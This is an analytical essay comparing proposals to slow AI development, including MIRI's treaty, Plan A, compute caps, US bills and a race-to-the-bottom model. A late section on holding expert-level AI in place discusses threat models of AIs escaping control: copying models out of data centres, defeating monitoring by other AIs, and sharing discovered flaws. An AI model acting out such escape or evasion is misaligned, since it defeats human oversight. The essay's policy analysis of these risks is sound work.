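The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to halt work toward it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would start as the only members of an executive council and would bring in as many other states as possible. A technical body would run inspections.

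The treaty would limit how much computation may go into training a model, measured in FLOPs, which are basic arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Developers could freely train models with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10<sup>24</sup> training would be illegal. That ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computation. People could keep using models that already exist, but nobody could train a new one above the ceiling.

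To enforce the limit, states would find existing chips, track new ones and move any large group of them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in two weeks but would need four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small legal cluster could therefore train a medium-sized model without approval, but would struggle to train one above the ceiling.

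#### Why the treaty also restricts research

A fixed limit on operations gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would produce what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, without needing permission. A single advance can bring a larger drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. A completely different approach to AI might need far less.

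The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

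States outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

#### What its drafters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also accept that a state that quits the treaty could resume AI development quickly because the treaty allows chips to exist. Dismantling the chips and the supply chain would force that state to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding, but they judged that step too costly to propose.

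They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, in late 2025, which was their most important condition. If developers had already trained a model that could automate much of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, because people could do damage just by running the model. Inspectors would then have to watch how people use AI, which is far more intrusive.

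METR's assessment of Anthropic a year later suggests that this condition is already weakening. Existing models noticeably speed up AI research, and the treaty would leave them in use. The research ban would prohibit using them for such research, but a government that hid some researchers could hide their AI assistants too. A version of the treaty drafted today would need much stronger rules on running models.

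### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike MIRI's halt, Plan A combines slower AI development with a stop at a chosen level.

The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips and declare where their existing ones are. They would then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", and let each other's auditors in. Each country would keep regulating its own companies. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek could still train models and sell access to them, but only up to a ceiling on ability that both governments would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop raising the ceiling, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use systems at that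 level to work on alignment.

A limit on what AI can do is closer to what people fear than a limit on computing operations, but it is harder to apply. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a method for AI to learn quickly on the job, but the method breaks the usual alignment techniques. The Chinese regulator approves it and the American government objects. The two governments would have to settle the dispute through argument and ordinary threats such as tariffs, unless one was frightened enough to wreck the whole arrangement. Kokotajlo says his main worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Under MIRI's treaty, an inspector who finds a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations does not have to judge whether the AI is dangerous.

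#### Destroying compute if the deal fails

Plan A would let companies keep building data centres while governments held back the software, the combination Sotala and Yampolskiy warned about. If the deal collapsed, developers could restart the race with far more compute than they had before it was made.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. He bases this on the scenario's growth in compute, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and on the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast.

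The AI Futures Project proposes making new compute easy for a rival to destroy. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Governments could also build data centres within a rival's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize or disable its rival's new chips without firing missiles at the rival's home territory. Kokotajlo wants the consequences of doing so to be serious enough to deter either side from doing it over a trade dispute.

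The idea resembles the earlier concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They described a world in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Under Plan A, states would agree in advance to make such sabotage easy.

Davidson doubts that countries would retaliate against a cheat. Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects retaliation, but here the country that retaliates also expects to lose its own data centres, which gives it a reason to do nothing. It would have to act within days and destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots as well, or the cheat could soon rebuild. By then, the factories and robots might make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because destroying the new chips would cut its compute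 from about half of America's to about a tenth.

Kokotajlo accepts that a country might call the others' bluff. He replies that the others would hold back only if they thought the danger was moderate, and that the world would by then have had several years to prepare. This is a fair argument for preferring the plan to no deal, but the basic problem remains that the threat becomes less believable as economies come to depend on the chips, just when the stockpile is most dangerous.

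Davidson would instead freeze chip production first and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Spare compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as AI that reasons in readable text, even if one of those methods needed ten times as much computing power to run.

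#### The alternatives

The scenario includes shorter sketches of four other courses the United States could take:

| Plan | What the United States does | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China | About ten years slower, including a halt near the level of top experts |
| B | Slows its own companies and sabotages Chinese AI to stay ahead | Slower for as long as sabotage preserves the lead |
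| C | Slows its own companies, but only as far as its lead over China allows | A few months slower |
| D | Lets companies race | No delay |
| S | Joins other countries in shutting down the development of new models | Halt, with existing models still in use |

MIRI's treaty is a detailed version of Plan S. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but expects it to be less stable than a slowdown. Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Soares doubts that people working with AI would find correct answers about alignment, or would listen if the correct answer was to stop. But he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

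### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could already do much of the work of counting chips by watching them leave the factory, comparing deliveries with sales records, measuring a site's electricity use and walking through the building. Establishing what the chips are doing is harder, and MIRI's team expects inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Software that lets chips report remotely on their own work is at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some versions by refusing to install an update.

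Both plans depend especially on telling training apart from inference, which means running a finished model for users. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer users by itself. A device that limits traffic between groups could therefore make large-scale training impractical without stopping normal service. The distinction is not exact, because in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored, much of the computation is running the model.

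Much of this equipment still has to be built. Kokotajlo's list includes verification devices, kits that restrict existing data centres to inference, and tools that let an auditor check a computation without seeing customers' data. Alexander says getting the monitoring technology ready would take one to two years, though he has recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he may be more optimistic than a neutral engineer. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Time is therefore a much bigger obstacle than money. If AI could take over AI research in 2027, as the forecasters quoted earlier now expect, a programme that started today might finish too late.

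Plan A also relies on outsiders for some of the checking. Companies would publish logs from their training data centres in real time, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or pass off dangerous work as harmless. Rival companies would have the expertise to spot such violations and a reason to look for them.

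Some chips would escape any inventory. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan put the chance of a covert project reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%, well below the chance that the deal itself would fail. Kokotajlo adds that if a few hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the large open data centres would do it in months if nobody restrained them. That would make a deal harder to enforce, but it would also make having no deal more dangerous.

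### Capping the use of AI as well

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on both training and running AI systems. He wants governments to stop the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI", such as a highly intelligent program that does a single job.

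He proposes four measures. Developers would measure and report all the compute they use. Governments would set hard caps on it, written into law and built into chips, much as phones have built-in security. Anyone who developed a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if the victim couldn't prove carelessness. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could develop or deploy them, while simpler ones would face lighter rules.

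The cap on operation is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because it would directly limit how many AI researchers a company could run. MIRI's limits would not restrict that number as long as the company used existing models for permitted purposes. Liability would also be easier to introduce than a treaty, since one country can adopt it alone. But it relies on companies fearing lawsuits, and one that expects to win the race to superintelligence may not fear them much.

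| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | A level of ability, raised jointly | Hard cap on compute |
| Running models | Allowed at monitored sites | Allowed, with privacy for customers | Hard cap on compute |
| Research | Dangerous topics banned | Published | Liability for the most dangerous systems |
| Main means of enforcement | Inspection, sanctions, disruption | Mutual inspection, destruction of new compute | National law and limits built into chips |

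### Whether to publish AI research or restrict it

MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about research. MIRI would ban the most dangerous kinds, while under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, companies would publish nearly everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons for openness. Safety researchers everywhere could study the strongest systems, and the public could find out what values a company was training into them. Companies in other countries could catch up, so no single firm would control the best AI. Publication might also weaken the motive to race, because a company could not profit from keeping a discovery to itself. Boaz Barak of OpenAI doesn't agree with the whole plan, but he said he loves its push for transparency.

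The claim about motives is the weakest of these. Critics point out that researchers freely published many of the discoveries behind modern AI, including the transformer, and that this is a large part of why the field moved so fast. Scientists also compete for prestige, which they gain by publishing. A company might still profit from being first by a few months.

Publication would also spread methods to people whom inspectors aren't monitoring. If the threefold annual improvement continued for ten years, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 59,000. A model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take less than 10<sup>22</sup>, which 16 chips could perform in a few days. The actual decline would probably be smaller, because researchers need large amounts of compute to test ideas and both plans would limit their access to it. But even a much slower decline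 would matter for a plan meant to last decades.

The AI Futures Project expects most dangerous methods to be of little use without huge data centres. One defender of the plan estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a covert project would gain fairly little from openly published research. But if someone finds a far more efficient learning method that works on modest hardware, a single paper describing it could undo the restriction, and nobody could take the information back.

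Davidson also warns that regulators under Plan A could forbid companies to use a published method, but the instructions would remain public, so a country that left the deal could apply all the forbidden methods at once. Openness would also let China catch up with the United States in algorithms. He worries that if the deal then failed, China might win the race and a single dictator might rule the world. Still, he thinks Plan A reduces the risk from AI itself by much more than it increases the risk of dictatorship. He suggests steering companies towards algorithms that work only at large scale or on the chips in inspected data centres.

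Much of the benefit of openness is possible without full publication. Outsiders can check a model's values if they know its training data, its instructions and the results of safety tests. They don't need to know how to train it with a tenth of the compute. Governments could require developers to publish the data, instructions and test results, but let only inspectors and selected rivals see the efficient training methods. Safety researchers would lose some useful detail, and officials would have to decide what counts as such a method. Still, this looks safer than full publication for a restriction that has to last decades.

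### What American law offers

A country can restrict its own companies without a treaty. As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

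- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

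The power to limit the growth of capabilities comes closest to pacing AI development. Requiring approval before release would do less, because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, with unreleased models. The draft SAFE AI Act would put officials where they could notice this, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would take effect around the end of 2028.

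Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law either. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would target an intelligence explosion more precisely, but lawmakers would have to define recursive self-improvement, since a literal ban on AI that helps build AI would forbid what the leading companies do every day.

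Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule. AI companies now spend perhaps half of their compute on research and training, and the law could limit that share to 20%, leaving 80% for customers. He guesses that progress would slow by 25% or 50%. The formula used earlier gives similar figures. Cutting research compute from 50% to 20% of the total would slow human researchers by about a third, or slow progress by 60% if AI did all the research. Officials could check compliance without understanding any algorithms, and customers would probably pay less for AI. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start with its own rules and then ask China to match them.

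Such a rule would cap the share of a company's compute used for research, but not the amount. A company whose total compute grew two and a half times could use as much for research as it did before the rule, and at recent rates of growth this might take less than a year. Lawmakers would have to lower the percentage repeatedly or limit total compute.

### Lost benefits and state power

Any of these limits would delay cures, inventions and wealth. Alexander writes that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and pandemics. He sees this as a reason to delay AI for decades at most rather than centuries.

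Defenders of a slowdown reply that it would still leave plenty of progress. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI stopped improving today, people would spend twenty years finding uses for it, with effects as large as the internet's. In Plan A, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. Mowshowitz considers the economic forecasts too optimistic, though not crazy, and the case for delay is stronger without them. Kokotajlo's point about existing models is sounder, since businesses haven't finished adapting to them.

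The reply is convincing only to people who think superintelligence is near and dangerous. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible, and someone who agrees with him would see large drawbacks and almost no benefit in Plan A. Mowshowitz rightly says that such people should oppose it. Restrictions set in advance to start only when AI reaches a given level of ability would burden sceptics much less, because they think AI will never reach that level. But developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so MIRI wants to stop development well before that point.

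Critics also fear giving governments so much control over computing. MIRI's team concedes that officials who can centralise data centres, monitor training and track researchers could abuse those powers. It argues that an unrestricted race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Its proposed safeguards are narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared among several countries.

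MIRI's limits would be more intrusive than the nuclear comparison suggests. Many ordinary businesses and universities, which don't keep reactors, own more than 16 advanced chips and would have to move them into monitored buildings. Still, the limits would affect few private individuals, and the research ban would help keep it that way. If algorithms kept improving until a home computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor home computers or give up the restriction. MIRI's team says monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

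Plan A spreads power more widely, with several companies in several countries at a similar level and the public able to see how they train their models. Its weak point is the national government. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government convinced of the danger would be unlikely to leave AI in private hands and might take over the companies, using powers the United States already has. Kokotajlo wants Congress or the Supreme Court to be able to check a president's decisions about AI, but says the details need more research.

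## How long a restriction could last

Four things can weaken a restriction on AI. Better algorithms let developers build more capable AI within the same limit on compute. A covert project, hidden from inspectors, can exceed the limit. Governments can stop enforcing it. The fourth is a compute overhang, the unused computing power that builds up while the restriction is in force. It makes the jump in AI capabilities bigger when the restriction ends, which gives each country a reason to break the restriction before its rivals do.

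### Better algorithms

A cap on training compute stays the same while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a dangerous model would take *N* times more compute than the cap allows, and better methods divide that requirement by *g* every year. The cap stops preventing the model after

log *N* / log *g* years

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. If it took 10<sup>28</sup> operations with today's methods, that would be 10,000 times the ceiling in MIRI's treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would reach the ceiling in a little over eight years.

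Years until a run at the cap is enough:

| Annual fall in compute needed | Model needs 100 times the cap | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 2-fold | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 | 51 | 76 |

At the threefold rate, making the cap a hundred times stricter gains only about four years. Slowing the fall from threefold to 1.5-fold a year makes any cap last 2.7 times as long.

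There is some evidence that the fall is slower for small training runs. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations on small models, added estimates from other papers for the rest, and accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the remainder came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the ceiling in the example would hold for 23 years.

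That slower rate fits a small hidden cluster better than a legal run at MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run of that size uses about three times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and at that scale transformers far outperform LSTMs.

Methods that help only at scale may also take little compute to discover. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, each much weaker than an H100. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. His best guess is that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed half of them. MIRI's treaty would let people own sixteen. If half the innovations meant half the progress, the threefold fall would become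 1.7-fold and the ceiling would hold for 17 years. This is only a rough guide, because innovations differ enormously in importance.

The claim that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale may be roughly right about who can use new methods, but Barnett's count suggests that people can find them without large-scale compute. The claim is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, which supports MIRI's decision to restrict research as well as compute.

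Cheaper chips reduce the cost of breaking a limit counted in operations, though they don't weaken the limit itself. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that better hardware and algorithms could cut the price of a billion-dollar system to between $1 million and $10 million during a five-year pause. This estimate assumes both keep improving at their usual rate, which a restriction is meant to prevent. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. He wants the deal to achieve its purpose before then, within a few decades at most.

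### Covert projects

Plan A estimates how many chips could go missing by following the sales records, in steps described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) declare their purchases first. Within a year, every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's compute, by then about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has to account for its chips. About 1% of sales can't be traced, mostly because the chips were smuggled or scrapped. Satellite images reveal half of that 1%, and governments offer money and amnesty for the rest.

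A state that set out to cheat could hide more. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the team's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of discovery. Alexander's figure of 98.5% found is thus near the pessimistic end of the range. According to Plan A's main text, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

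The authors expect such a project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Their rule is that ten times the compute makes an explosion five times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken the leaders a year would take the project about 11 years. Alexander likewise reports an estimate of more than a decade. Published research would speed the project up, which is one reason Plan A steers progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms.

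The estimate of about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach top-expert AI before 2040 depends on this slowness and on the difficulty of keeping a secret for so long. The authors also think the project would struggle to use legally available expert-level AIs for its research, because other systems would monitor how people used them. By 2040, they expect new technology, including reliable lie detectors, to show whether anyone is cheating. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors at only about two in three.

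Today's chip tracking gives little confidence that any of this would work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reports by six news outlets that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which would fall just below the 2,800 threshold. A treaty would be more likely to work, because China would help inspect the supply chain instead of benefiting from the smuggling. But inspectors would have to start from existing records, which already omit smuggled chips.

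Another objection is that a project that discovered a learning method as efficient as the brain's would have no shortage of compute. One reader estimates that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million brains. Plan A answers that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that sudden jumps on modest hardware have been rare. This is reasonable as a base rate, but the deal would also put far more researchers, both human and artificial, on the problem.

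Some critics think the worry about covert projects is excessive. One reader, who would rather dismantle chip production, estimated a more than 70% chance that spies would uncover a covert project, and said most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a project that needed 11 years would have to replace its hardware twice while every chip factory was monitored.

The starting date may matter more than any of these points. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that covert projects become much more dangerous if the deal starts deep into the intelligence explosion, and the scenario assumes a start about a year before AI can automate coding. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. The team's November forecasts, made after METR's report, predicted a Superhuman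 AI Researcher in 2027. If either date is right, any covert project would have its own AI researchers from the first day of a deal reached in 2029, and 10% would be much too low. The team also had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and says it remains very uncertain.

### The compute overhang

Tom Davidson warns that a failed Plan A could end in an explosion lasting less than a day. This estimate comes from the same rule about compute. By 2040 the scenario has ten thousand times the compute, which makes the explosion 625 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year takes 14 hours.

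Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the basic point. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if the deal broke down, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would have otherwise. That would make the explosion 5 to 25 times as fast.

The figure of 14 hours is probably far too short. As a commenter on Forethought's article points out, compute can't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, the next attempt has to wait a week, however many chips are free. Suppose such waiting makes up a tenth of the original year. The explosion would then take 37 days even if everything else ran 625 times faster, and 50 days if it ran 25 times faster. Ord's point about the interval between AI generations works the same way. But governments would struggle to respond in five weeks too, so the correction matters more for forecasting than for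 planning.

The harm from the overhang depends on what would have happened without a deal. In Forethought's article, Davidson says that someone who thinks an unrestricted explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. Someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, should worry much more, because Plan A could supply the missing compute.

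The overhang could also end the deal. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute for a very fast intelligence explosion. Each would know that one secret attempt could decide the contest within days or weeks, and a government that feared a rival's attempt might make its own first.

Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if anyone cheats. Davidson doubts that a government would do this, or that it could act in time. If inspectors took several days to notice, the cheat could copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its chips. It might also have secretly disabled the shut-off mechanisms, or have troops ready to fly in and defend the buildings. If a third power such as Europe had some data centres within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European attempt to cheat, and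 China might be colluding with Europe.

Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy a large part of the world economy, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to the arrangement.

### Political collapse

The authors consider political failure a much bigger threat than covert projects. They estimate about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or significantly degrade before 2040. Over roughly ten years, that is a risk of about 7% a year. If the risk stayed constant, the deal would have a one in four chance of lasting twenty years and a one in eight chance of lasting thirty.

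As arms control precedents, Alexander cites START and New START, under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons for a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years before the United States left. New START was formally in force from 2011 to 2026, but on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. An AI deal that depended on inspectors would have become useless under the same conditions.

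The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more hopeful case. It has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced that it was withdrawing. But the treaty lets the five main nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI deal would mostly restrain the two strongest countries. New START is the closer comparison, and its inspections lasted nine years, less time than Plan A needs.

A deal that began in 2029 would have to outlast the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. China's leader, Xi Jinping, is 73 and would be 87 in 2040. Davidson thinks the deal would be stable only while both governments remained convinced that a fast explosion was unacceptably dangerous. A successful deal might weaken that conviction by preventing frightening incidents.

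Agreements can also weaken without anyone leaving. One reader of the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle, opens talks with its Indian counterpart. By the time the talks make progress, European and American companies have copied the method, nothing terrible has happened, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The reader doubted that rules on algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

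Eli Lifland expects a shorter delay than the scenario he helped write describes. According to Hamamoto, Lifland expects AI to take about six years to go from automating coding to being capable of taking over if the United States attempted Plan A from early 2029, and about one year in an open race. That is a delay of around five years, whereas the scenario delays superintelligence by ten, though the milestones aren't quite the same.

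The authors expect a complete halt to do no better. They think even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime because researchers would have only weaker systems to study. Some readers disagreed. One thought a long halt would probably hold once governments had shown they were serious, and that a century might make great powers as friendly as France and Germany have become since 1926. Two countries are weak evidence for that, especially since they fought each other in a world war within the first two decades of that period.

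### Restricting the supply of chips

Governments could severely limit the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve. One reader of the announcement thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. *Additional research for Plan A* says limiting compute would be easier to enforce than the published plan, which relies mainly on limiting algorithms.

Under the AI Futures Project's rule, stretching a one-year explosion to 15 years would require governments to limit developers to about a fiftieth of the compute they would otherwise have had. Stretching it to 30 years would require a limit of less than a hundredth. An early freeze on chip production would achieve part of this reduction, since companies are adding chips so quickly, and slower progress before the explosion would add some years. But 30 years seems unachievable unless governments also retire existing chips or let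 them wear out.

A more drastic version would destroy many of the chips, the factories and the machines that equip them. Its proposer estimated that a country which then broke the deal would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train advanced AI again, long enough to negotiate a new deal. The best available test of this estimate is China's attempt to copy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. Another reader dated the effort to roughly 2019 and cited a Reuters report that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in 2025, with working chips planned for 2028. That is about nine years, even with experienced people and access to parts of the existing supply chain. The lower end of the estimate therefore looks reasonable, at least until a government secretly trains replacement experts.

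One of Plan A's authors thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of data centres, but could give its owners a decisive advantage in a world that had given them up. By 2040, those owners might also have made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient.

The proposer reasonably replied that under Plan A, a covert project that built a smarter AI could try to seize some of the enormous existing data centres and robot factories. If none had been built, the project would first have to build its own industry, which other countries would probably notice and bomb.

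Chip limits would leave a smaller overhang but erode faster, because each improvement in algorithms reduces the hardware needed for dangerous AI. This seems worthwhile if the deal has only an even chance of lasting ten years, since there would be years to respond to its collapse instead of weeks. Chip limits would be politically harder, though. The proposer guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock-market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one caused by announcing the end of advanced chip-making.

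### Holding expert-level AI in place

Plan A would halt AI capabilities at the level of top human experts in 2035 and hold them there for about five years. Some readers think this is impossible. One argued that people would lose control of the millions of AIs the plan permits, which would then produce superintelligence within a few years regardless of regulations. On this view, inspections and treaties could not prolong the pause.

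The case for a long restriction is that anyone trying to build a superintelligence would struggle to do so. Legal projects would be open to inspection, and covert ones would have too few chips. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that, by Alexander's account, copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

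These safeguards would have to work on a very large scale. Kokotajlo talks of a billion AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed. During a five-year pause, they would do as much work as one person could do in 500 billion years. A safeguard that failed only once in a trillion such years would still have about a 40% chance of failing during the pause. Real failures wouldn't be independent, and people would strengthen the defences after each attempt they caught. But one success might be enough, and an AI that found a flaw could share it with others.

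The paper concedes that if these controls can't hold top-expert AI, governments would have to stop at a lower level. That risk is a good reason to choose the lower level from the start, since regulators might not discover the failure until after the AIs had escaped.

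## Why developers and states race and when they would stop

The AI Futures Project expects politics to end its proposed deal sooner than cheating would. Governments will keep to a limit on AI only while they prefer holding back to racing, which depends on what they think would follow from winning or losing. Race dynamics, the pressure to go faster or take less care because a rival might win, can lead each side to make choices that leave both worse off.

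### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

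A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill usually decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

In one example, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.1, and both know this. If A takes full precautions, it scores 0.5, and B can beat it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.6. B has an incentive to do so because it thinks A's success would be no better than a disaster. A can be sure of winning only if it scores 1.1, which is what B would score with no precautions. To reach that score, A has to lower its safety to 0.4, which exposes everyone to a 60% chance of disaster.

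With enmity at 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.8 and the risk would be 20%. B would then rather let A win with a fairly safe AI than win with a much more dangerous one.

If each team knows only its own capability, A's best choice is a safety level of half its capability, or 0.75, and the risk is 25%. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both take full precautions. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but would also lower its chance of building an AI that works by half a point.

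Averaging over all possible capabilities, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
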